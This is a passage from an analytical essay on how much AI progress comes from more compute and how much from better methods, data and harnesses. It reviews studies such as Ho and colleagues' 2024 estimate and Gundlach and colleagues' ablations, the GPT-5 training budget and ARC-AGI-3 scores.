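Sutton chose his examples after he knew how they had ended. A fair test would also count the general methods that used a lot of compute and failed. In the late 1950s, for instance, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a search program meant to work on any well-defined problem. It could solve puzzles but not much else. Sutton's defenders can reply that it needed more computing power or a better way of searching, but the first reply could be used to excuse almost any failure, and the second would mean the credit belongs to an idea. Like the strong scaling hypothesis, Sutton's lesson has no date by which it must come true.

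Some researchers have looked beyond the original four cases. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, that found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. However, papers accepted by a leading conference are mostly successes, so the problem of selection remains. The article also describes a comparison in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), in which general techniques for keeping training stable did better than techniques designed for that field. That supports Sutton's preference for general methods, but stabilising techniques are ideas too, and their success does not show that compute mattered more.

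Compute and ideas have also helped each other. Researchers with faster machines can test more ideas, and companies buy more machines when an idea looks promising. DeepMind would probably not have used so much compute on Go without Monte Carlo tree search, and programmers in the 1970s lacked the compute to find out how well that method worked. The historical record can show that AI needed both, but it rarely shows how much each contributed, because researchers seldom held one fixed while the other changed. They can do so by training an old design and a new one with the same amount of compute.

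## Statistical estimates and controlled experiments on better algorithms

Researchers need a common unit to compare better methods with more computing power. They usually use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a better method. If an old training method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a given error and a new one needs 10^19, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this gain over time. It includes improvements in network designs and training procedures, and often in training text, because the effects of better methods and better data are hard to separate.

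Some researchers measure the gain by training old and new designs themselves. Others infer it from the published results of hundreds of models.

### Training networks to an old standard

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares how many FLOP different networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, whose success in 2012 started the present wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label for about 79 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a large test collection. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet to do as well, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown estimate that Moore's law made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

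Small training choices affected the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. A minor change to the training settings of the later networks often made them look two to four times more efficient.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain from better methods. But they thought that new abilities were probably a larger part of progress than compute savings on existing ones. Nobody can measure the compute saved on an ability that no earlier system had.

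### Progress as what compute leaves unexplained

Economists often estimate technological progress by calculating how much output growth extra workers and machines would explain, then attributing the rest to technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in the same way. They use a scaling law to calculate the improvement expected from more compute, then attribute the rest to better methods.

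The best-known estimate, that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, comes from the study of language models that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They collected the errors of 231 language models on standard collections of text and fitted a scaling law with one term for the number of parameters, N, and another for the number of training tokens, D. They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow with the date of publication:

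L = A / (N · e^(gY))^α + B / (D · e^(hY))^β

Y is the number of years since the start, and g and h are the yearly rates at which methods improve in their use of parameters and data. (They left out the floor on the error because they could not estimate it precisely from their data.) If a model from 2020 has a lower error than a model from 2015 with the same N and D, only g and h can account for the difference.

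The 95 per cent confidence interval for the estimated eight-month halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, the compute needed would fall about 380-fold if it halved every 14 months and about 17 million-fold if it halved every 5 months.

Their central estimate implies a gain from better methods of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the compute in training runs grew about a million-fold. Since the two factors multiply, people usually compare them on a logarithmic scale, by counting factors of ten. Methods contributed 4.3 factors of ten and compute contributed 6, so methods get about 42 per cent of the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counts the period from 2012 and puts the growth in compute at seven factors of ten, which lowers the share for methods to about 38 per cent.

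Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had applied to image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. By this measure, methods contributed only 5 to 40 per cent of the improvement in language models. Their share was about 41 per cent between a network from 2012 and one from 2016, but only about 7 per cent between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

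They were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure. They had not directly observed a gain that large in their data, and they saw no compelling evidence that today's methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. Compute and methods had also improved together, as in computer chess, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Laboratories choose their own compute

Another problem with published results is that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after small trials show how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this can distort estimates based on them.

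The formula treats all models of the same date as equally well designed, but some laboratories have better methods than others. If those laboratories also use more data, the fitted formula attributes some of the gains from their methods to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if they use less data because they can already beat their rivals. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year was estimated at 16.5 per cent when better methods went with more data, and at 93 per cent when they went with less. He warned against taking the exact figures too seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

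Whitfill found a hint that Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress is too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the reducible error falls with the amount of data at an exponent of about 0.37, while their fit gave about 0.04. If their fit underestimates the effect of data, it overestimates the effect of methods, and Whitfill's first guess was that they had overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Because progress compounds, a rate nine times lower would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to roughly threefold. He described this as very much a first pass, because the studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues had attributed their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. His note shows that the error could be very large, but it does not establish its size or direction.

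### Estimates since late 2025

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated algorithmic progress from test scores instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. Their estimates of the rate of progress were higher than those of earlier studies, but they considered the results broadly consistent. They assumed that one number can describe what a model can do, while acknowledging that this isn't true. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than the scale predicted and worse on a benchmark that uses images, so how much compute better methods save probably depends on the skill.

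Cunningham and colleagues collected other recent estimates. In 2025, Whitfill and two co-authors estimated the yearly reduction in compute at 3.5-fold, and in 2026 Anson Ho estimated it at tenfold. Both figures cover initial training and the refinements developers make afterward. The last column of the table shows the total reduction if each rate lasted ten years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over ten years |
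|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 1.7-fold | 180-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training of language models | 2.8-fold | 33,000-fold |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | Language models, including later refinements | 3.5-fold | 280,000-fold |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Language models, including later refinements | 10-fold | 10 billion-fold |

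The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, but even the two figures for language models with later refinements differ by a factor of more than 30,000 after ten years. Cunningham and colleagues add that the compute used by models since 2024 is uncertain because companies publish so little about it. This limits the accuracy of any estimate of algorithmic progress made by subtracting the contribution of compute.

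### Taking a language model apart

Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers assign the methods and the amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar in a paper first posted in November 2025, and they have since revised its totals.

The experiments began with ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure the loss in performance. The researchers changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

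| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| The AdamW procedure for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| The SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Other common schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

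People often estimate total progress by multiplying such gains together, but the product can be far too large. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back at once, they expected efficiency to fall by a factor of 3.55, and it fell by 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicted an advantage of 21.7-fold, and the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. (The measured figures are themselves rough. When they used individual training runs instead of fitted curves, they got 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9.)

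Their explanation is that components are made to work together. If a mechanic puts the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car, the car may run worse than the original Model T did, because the rest of the car doesn't suit that engine. Measuring progress in engines, gearboxes or brakes by swapping in the old part would therefore overstate it.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for improvements they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The total still came to about 76-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

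### An advantage that grows with compute

The ablations all used one small model. To test whether the gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They also trained a "retro" Transformer with the older components. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest error it reached at each level of compute.

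The modern and retro Transformers had nearly the same exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, so the newer components helped by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067, so halving its reducible error takes about 31,000 times the compute, compared with about 1,700 times for the modern Transformer.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as the target error gets lower. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the error to within 3.4 of its floor, and 29 times as much to bring it to within 2.5. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with the amount of compute used.

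Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent improvement, this time by calculation. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. A recipe that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 put most of any extra compute into a larger model. With a hundred times the compute, the model would be about 29 times larger but train on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that the two should grow at about the same rate, or roughly tenfold each in this case. Following the 2020 recipe wastes little compute in a modest training run and much more in a huge one. But nobody knows how many developers followed it, so the historical gain from correcting it is uncertain.

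The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training budget they use for 2023:

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
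| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Better data or many small improvements that nobody has measured might explain the difference.

The two studies disagree much more about the Transformer than about the total gain. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at about 6.6-fold for a budget of 10^22 FLOP, with an upper limit of 28-fold, while Gundlach and colleagues got 352-fold at almost the same budget. The formula Ho and colleagues used probably explains part of the gap, because it allows the Transformer to cut error by a fixed percentage but not to make error fall faster with scale. Ho and colleagues also included many improved versions of the LSTM among their older models, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with a plain LSTM.

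### Why both sides can claim the result

Defenders of the driver claim, that growth in compute is the main cause of AI progress, can point out that most of the 3,360-fold gain was available only to people with very large training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the roughly 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. If training budgets had stayed small, researchers would have seen the Transformer as a useful improvement but might never have learned how much more it helps at larger scales.

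Critics can point out that the largest gain came from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer, a new design that people had to invent before anyone could scale it up. A developer who kept the LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match an early Transformer at the 2023 budget.

Both arguments are sound, because the benefit came from combining compute and methods. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the two as separate trends. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, and they multiply the two to find that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. If the trends were independent, effective compute would keep growing threefold a year even after companies stopped buying chips. But if most algorithmic progress depends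 on scale, that progress would slow soon after growth in compute did.

Scale-dependent gains also make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline model. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, increasing only the compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger budget. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so by that comparison its rate of progress is zero. An economist who used the LSTM as the baseline would report steady algorithmic progress even though the company's algorithm had not changed.

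### Small models and a long extrapolation

The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the 6 × N × D rule and at the 40 tokens per parameter they used. The budget for 2023 is about 65,000 times larger. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way and kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. It ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they changed the gap without fixing the curves at any point they had measured. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in these tests, so that finding is more secure than the figure of 3,360.

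Even that finding depends on how well they trained the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the size of the training steps for both designs, but better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. They acknowledge this risk, noting that researchers long considered plain gradient descent much worse than newer procedures for training Transformers, until a recent study found settings that made it nearly as good. The experiments may also have understated the Transformer's advantage, because all the models read passages of only 128 tokens and Transformers are especially good at using long passages.

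The study did not compare training texts, so its total leaves out any gain from better data, which is a large omission. One paper it cites reports a tenfold gain in efficiency from a carefully selected collection of web text, although most older collections were within a factor of three of one another. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, most of what people call better algorithms is better data, and comparing only computing power and network design leaves out the main contributor.

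These experiments measured only prediction error. Some improvements matter a great deal to developers but hardly affect that error, such as changes that stop a training run from failing partway through. Others, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, make it more useful without making training more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to using about ten times the training compute, though each answer then takes more compute to produce.

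### Whether growing budgets chose the methods

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the usual assumption about methods and compute is wrong, and show what could replace it with two simple formulas. In both, T is training compute and A is the quality of the available methods:

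Capability = A × T

Capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T stays at 100 while A rises from 50 to 200. Under the usual formula, capability rises from 5,000 to 20,000. Under the alternative, it rises only to 10,000, which it reaches when A is 100, and stays there until compute increases. Cunningham and colleagues offer this as an extreme case. If it were close to the truth, a company that could not add compute would soon stop benefiting from its researchers' ideas.

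They also give an explanation that, if it is right, would make compute less of a limit. For more than a decade, AI researchers expected their budgets to grow each year, so they had good reason to look for methods that do well at large scale and little reason to perfect methods for small training runs. The methods they found would then depend on scale because researchers had been looking for methods that do. Economists call this directed technical change. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute, as some university laboratories already do.

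Both explanations fit the same history, but they lead to different forecasts. If the methods inherently depend on scale, a limit on compute would also hold back algorithmic progress. If researchers only chose methods to suit their compute budgets, a limit would slow progress for a while, and then it would continue in another direction.

One figure suggests that small training runs have room for improvement. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of error by a factor of 700. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of that gain came from replacing the LSTM, and the gain is far larger than the ablations would suggest. But training time can also fall because programmers use the same chips more efficiently, and the footnote doesn't describe the training runs. A better test would be to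 give several teams the same small budget for years and ask them to do as well as they could with it.

### Credit for a product

Suppose compute grows 100-fold and better methods make it 10 times as effective at every scale. Effective compute then grows from 1 to 1,000, a gain of 999. The question is how much of that gain came from compute.

Suppose more compute multiplies the total by 100 and better methods multiply it by 10. If compute grows first, the methods then take the total from 100 to 1,000, a gain of 900 out of 999, and get 90 per cent of the credit. If the methods come first, they take the total from 1 to 10 and get less than 1 per cent. The final system has both the compute and the methods, so it can't show which order is correct.

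Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average over all possible orders and give methods a share of about 45 per cent in this example. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for one factor of ten out of three, or 33 per cent, in any order. Both conventions are reasonable, and the choice between them partly explains why Ho and colleagues' data can support both a share of about 42 per cent for methods and a share of 5 to 40 per cent.

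The logarithmic scale loses this advantage when the gain from a new method depends on scale. For example, a new design might be equivalent to 10 times more compute at a small budget and 1,000 times more at a budget a million times larger. To match the new design at the larger budget, the old design would need a billion times the small budget, or nine factors of ten. If compute grows first, compute contributes six of these factors and the new design contributes three. If the new design comes first, the design contributes one and compute contributes eight. The share for methods is 33 per cent in the first order and 11 per cent in the second. Further experiments could not settle which share is right, because all the quantities are already known.

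People can still ask what would have happened if either compute or methods had stayed the same. In this example, freezing compute would have eliminated eight of the nine factors of ten, and freezing methods would have eliminated three. The losses add up to eleven because two of the factors needed both the new design and more compute, so they are counted twice.

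## Observations of released models

The largest language models cost too much for most researchers to train, so outsiders mostly learn about them by comparing the models that companies have released. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker uses such comparisons to argue that smaller models now routinely beat much larger ones, and that recent progress owes more to better data and training methods than to additional compute.

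### Size and compute

Two of Hooker's examples are widely repeated. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, which a large international group of researchers built. Aya 23 8B is from Cohere, where Hooker worked at the time. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's parameters in billions, so Aya has 4.5 per cent as many as BLOOM.

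These examples compare model sizes, but training compute also depends on the amount of training text. The table applies the 6 × N × D formula to the developers' published token counts and adds two larger Llama models.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 2022 | 0.37 trillion | 2 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
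| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Llama-3 8B used almost twice as much training compute as BLOOM, although BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters. If Llama-3 8B outperforms BLOOM, the model trained with more compute is the better one. Hooker also compares BLOOM with Aya 23 8B, but nobody outside Cohere can tell which of those two used more compute, because the company doesn't appear to have published a token count for Aya 23 8B. It would have matched BLOOM's compute at about 8 trillion tokens, roughly half of what Llama-3 8B was trained on.

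Her first pair, Falcon and Llama-3 8B, is better evidence. Falcon used about five times as much compute and performed worse. But Llama-3 8B came out only seven months later, and by the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by less than half in that time. Falcon was therefore probably weak for its compute even when it was new, and a critic who can choose any pair can always find a weak large model.

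Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) reports a wider trend on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Over two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59 to 77.15 per cent. The number of larger models scoring below the best small one also grew, though it would have grown anyway as people submitted more models. Some models had probably seen the leaderboard's questions in training, because the questions were public. Still, nearly doubling the score within the same size limit is a large change. The scores don't show how much of that change came from compute, since developers were also training small models on far more text, which takes more compute.

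The largest models clearly rank higher on another ranking, Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models. Hooker accepted this in *The changing space of optimization*, a 2025 lecture. The highest-ranked model with a known size was DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion parameters. But parameter counts can overstate or understate the computing power behind a model. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts and uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. An estimate in a forum discussion, *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, puts its initial training at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Falcon's.

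### How small models improved

Much of the improvement came from longer training. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a larger model learns more from each token, so a small model needs more training text to reach the same error. Early scaling laws therefore favoured large models, because they were meant only to minimise error for a given amount of training compute. By that standard, Llama-3 8B's training was wasteful. It used about 1,900 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's work on Chinchilla suggested about 20.

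The extra training makes sense once a company counts the compute needed to run the model. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the two totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. Falcon would reach that point at 10.5 trillion tokens, and Llama-3 8B could process the same number with less than a twentieth of the compute. *Foundations of GenIR* (2025) adds that the compute saved by using a small model can go toward generating several answers to a question. With the compute Falcon needs for one answer, a user could generate 22 with Llama-3 8B and keep the best.

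Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* cites Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B as an example of compute growing while model size stays the same. According to the table, Meta used 7.5 times as much compute for the newer model, and the whole increase went to training on more text. Someone tracking only parameter counts would have thought that Meta had stopped scaling.

Distillation is another way to improve a small model. A developer trains the small model, called the student, to imitate an existing large model, called the teacher. In the simplest version, the student is trained on text the teacher generates. In another, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. These probabilities provide more information than ordinary text because they also show which other words would have been reasonable.

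But distillation needs a teacher model, which also takes compute to train. Suppose training the teacher takes 10^25 FLOP and training a student takes 2 × 10^23. The student's own training uses a fiftieth of the teacher's compute. If the student's total includes the teacher's training, it is slightly more than the teacher's. If the company makes ten students from the same teacher and divides the teacher's compute among them, each student's total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. All three figures are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the company would have trained the teacher anyway. This problem affects one of the examples in Hooker's 2024 essay, which cites the Aya 23 paper as a case of distillation from larger models.

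Better data saves compute. In her lecture, Hooker described an experiment in which she and her colleagues removed low-value text from a training dataset. A model trained on as little as 30 per cent of the original text did better than one trained on all of it.

Hooker's research also suggests that additional parameters mainly help a model handle rare and unusual examples. When researchers removed 90 per cent of the parameters of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, after training, it lost only about 3 per cent of its performance, mainly on such examples. Hooker concludes that developers use an enormous amount of computing power to learn a small part of the data. However, rare cases can be valuable, such as an uncommon disease or a language with few speakers online, and they count for little in an average test score. Comparing average scores may therefore make small models look closer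 to large ones than they are.

Hooker now has a commercial interest in the question. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that her company, Adaption Labs, aims to build systems that use less compute than the leading models. (The companies that sell the largest models have an interest on the other side.)

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and reasoning models

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a better model trained with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this probably happened. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then refine it in post-training. Since 2024, post-training has included a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more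 likely, which produces a reasoning model.

Most developers had been spending about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this for GPT-4.5 with figures of $200 million and $2 million. It estimates that the new techniques could give the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving in pre-training as a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

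OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for the necessary experiments, and that competition made it hurry. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster.

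All these figures are for the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks it likely that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 is a better model made with less compute only when the final training run is counted alone. The choice of measure matters because most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

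The saving was also partly a one-off. Increasing a $2 million post-training budget tenfold costs an extra $18 million, which is little for a company spending $200 million on pre-training. Another tenfold increase brings post-training to $200 million, as much as the pre-training it was supposed to save. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies were increasing this kind of compute tenfold every four months, so post-training could not stay cheap for long.

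Toby Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the next phase in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He used charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing that the model's score on a mathematics competition rose with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning needed about twice as many factors of ten for the same improvement, so a gain that took 100 times more inference compute took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord then estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, roughly the step between one GPT generation and the next, would take about a thousandfold increase in inference compute or a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

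This is partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pre-training, it gets feedback on its prediction of every word. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 words and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord's numbers come mainly from one company's charts of one model, and better methods, such as grading each step of the reasoning, could change them. But if he is roughly right, companies had a brief period in which reinforcement learning gave large gains for little computing power, and further gains will depend more on models reasoning for longer when people use them.

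Defenders of the compute-centred view can fairly reply that inference compute also counts. On this view, GPT-5 shows only that developers had moved compute from one stage to another, and the claim that compute drives progress still holds if it refers to total compute. The reply also applies to Hooker. She told Kahn that inference compute gives "way more bang" than pre-training, and one of the successes in her lecture came from having a model produce up to five answers instead of one. This method uses compute more effectively but still requires more of it.

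Under this reply, however, a forecaster would have no single compute total to plot for GPT-5, because inference compute varies from one use to the next. Inference compute also has diminishing returns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically flatten out as a model gets more time to think.

### Chollet's tests and a change of harness

François Chollet, a software engineer who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what a system already knows, how much experience it gets and how far new tasks differ from old ones. If two people become equally good at an unfamiliar game, but one needed 50 moves to learn it and the other needed 5,000, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition. A developer can increase a system's skill at a known task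 by adding training data and compute, so a high score on such a task may show little intelligence in Chollet's sense.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that should be new to everyone who takes them. In the early versions, test-takers saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one into the other. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

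OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 with two harnesses, which are the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts at a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long records instead of losing them.

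| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the top row is the fairer comparison. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored far higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

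Both tests used the same model, so training compute cannot explain the difference. Inference compute probably can't either, because the adapter runs did better and seem to have used less of it. ARC Prize does not publish FLOP counts, but at maximum effort the adapter run cost a third less. Cost is a rough guide to compute, since a company can charge different prices for different kinds of token, but on the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

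The effort setting is also a poor guide to compute. In the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning effort cost the most, nearly twice as much as the run at maximum effort, probably because the model makes more moves when it thinks less about each one.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to about a sixth.

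These results are strong evidence that the design of the harness around a model can matter as much as the model's compute, at least on long tasks that need memory. But the model must also be capable. Sol still failed most of the test with its memory restored, and OpenAI trains its models to work with these two features, so the harness draws on abilities the model learned in training. ARC Prize reports both kinds of result because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use.

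Cheap design has beaten expensive training in other cases too. *Scaling AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, extrapolated a model's pass rate on one benchmark and found that a billion-dollar version would reach only about 80 per cent, a level people had already passed by using existing models more inventively. The first milestone prize in the 2026 ARC competition went to a small open model that plays the games by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* cites many reports that recent open models on home computers, with a good harness, come close to the best commercial coding systems of late 2025. These reports come from users rather than controlled tests.

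Astra also did well by Chollet's standard. In the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. However, the comparison counts only experience within the game. Astra had also trained on an enormous amount of text and many practice problems, far more experience than any person has, which Chollet's definition is supposed to take into account. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra matches people in general, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and clear goals.

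### Claims of a scaling wall

People have announced the end of scaling several times. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. In late 2024, many others came to believe scaling was over because GPT-4 had no obvious successor. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, as saying that "the 2010s were the age of scaling". However, they thought it was premature to declare model scaling dead.

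The claim that AI would hit a "wall" was wrong if it meant that AI systems would stop improving. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A point on the index has no meaning outside it, but scores on newer tests have also risen. On ARC-AGI-3 under the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent.

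A narrower claim is that more pre-training had stopped helping. A blog post by tmychow, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tests this with eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Because Meta's methods changed little in that time, differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. The post fits a trend to their scores and extends it to GPT-4.5, assuming it used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the trend. Pre-training still worked, but other ways of improving a model had become much cheaper.

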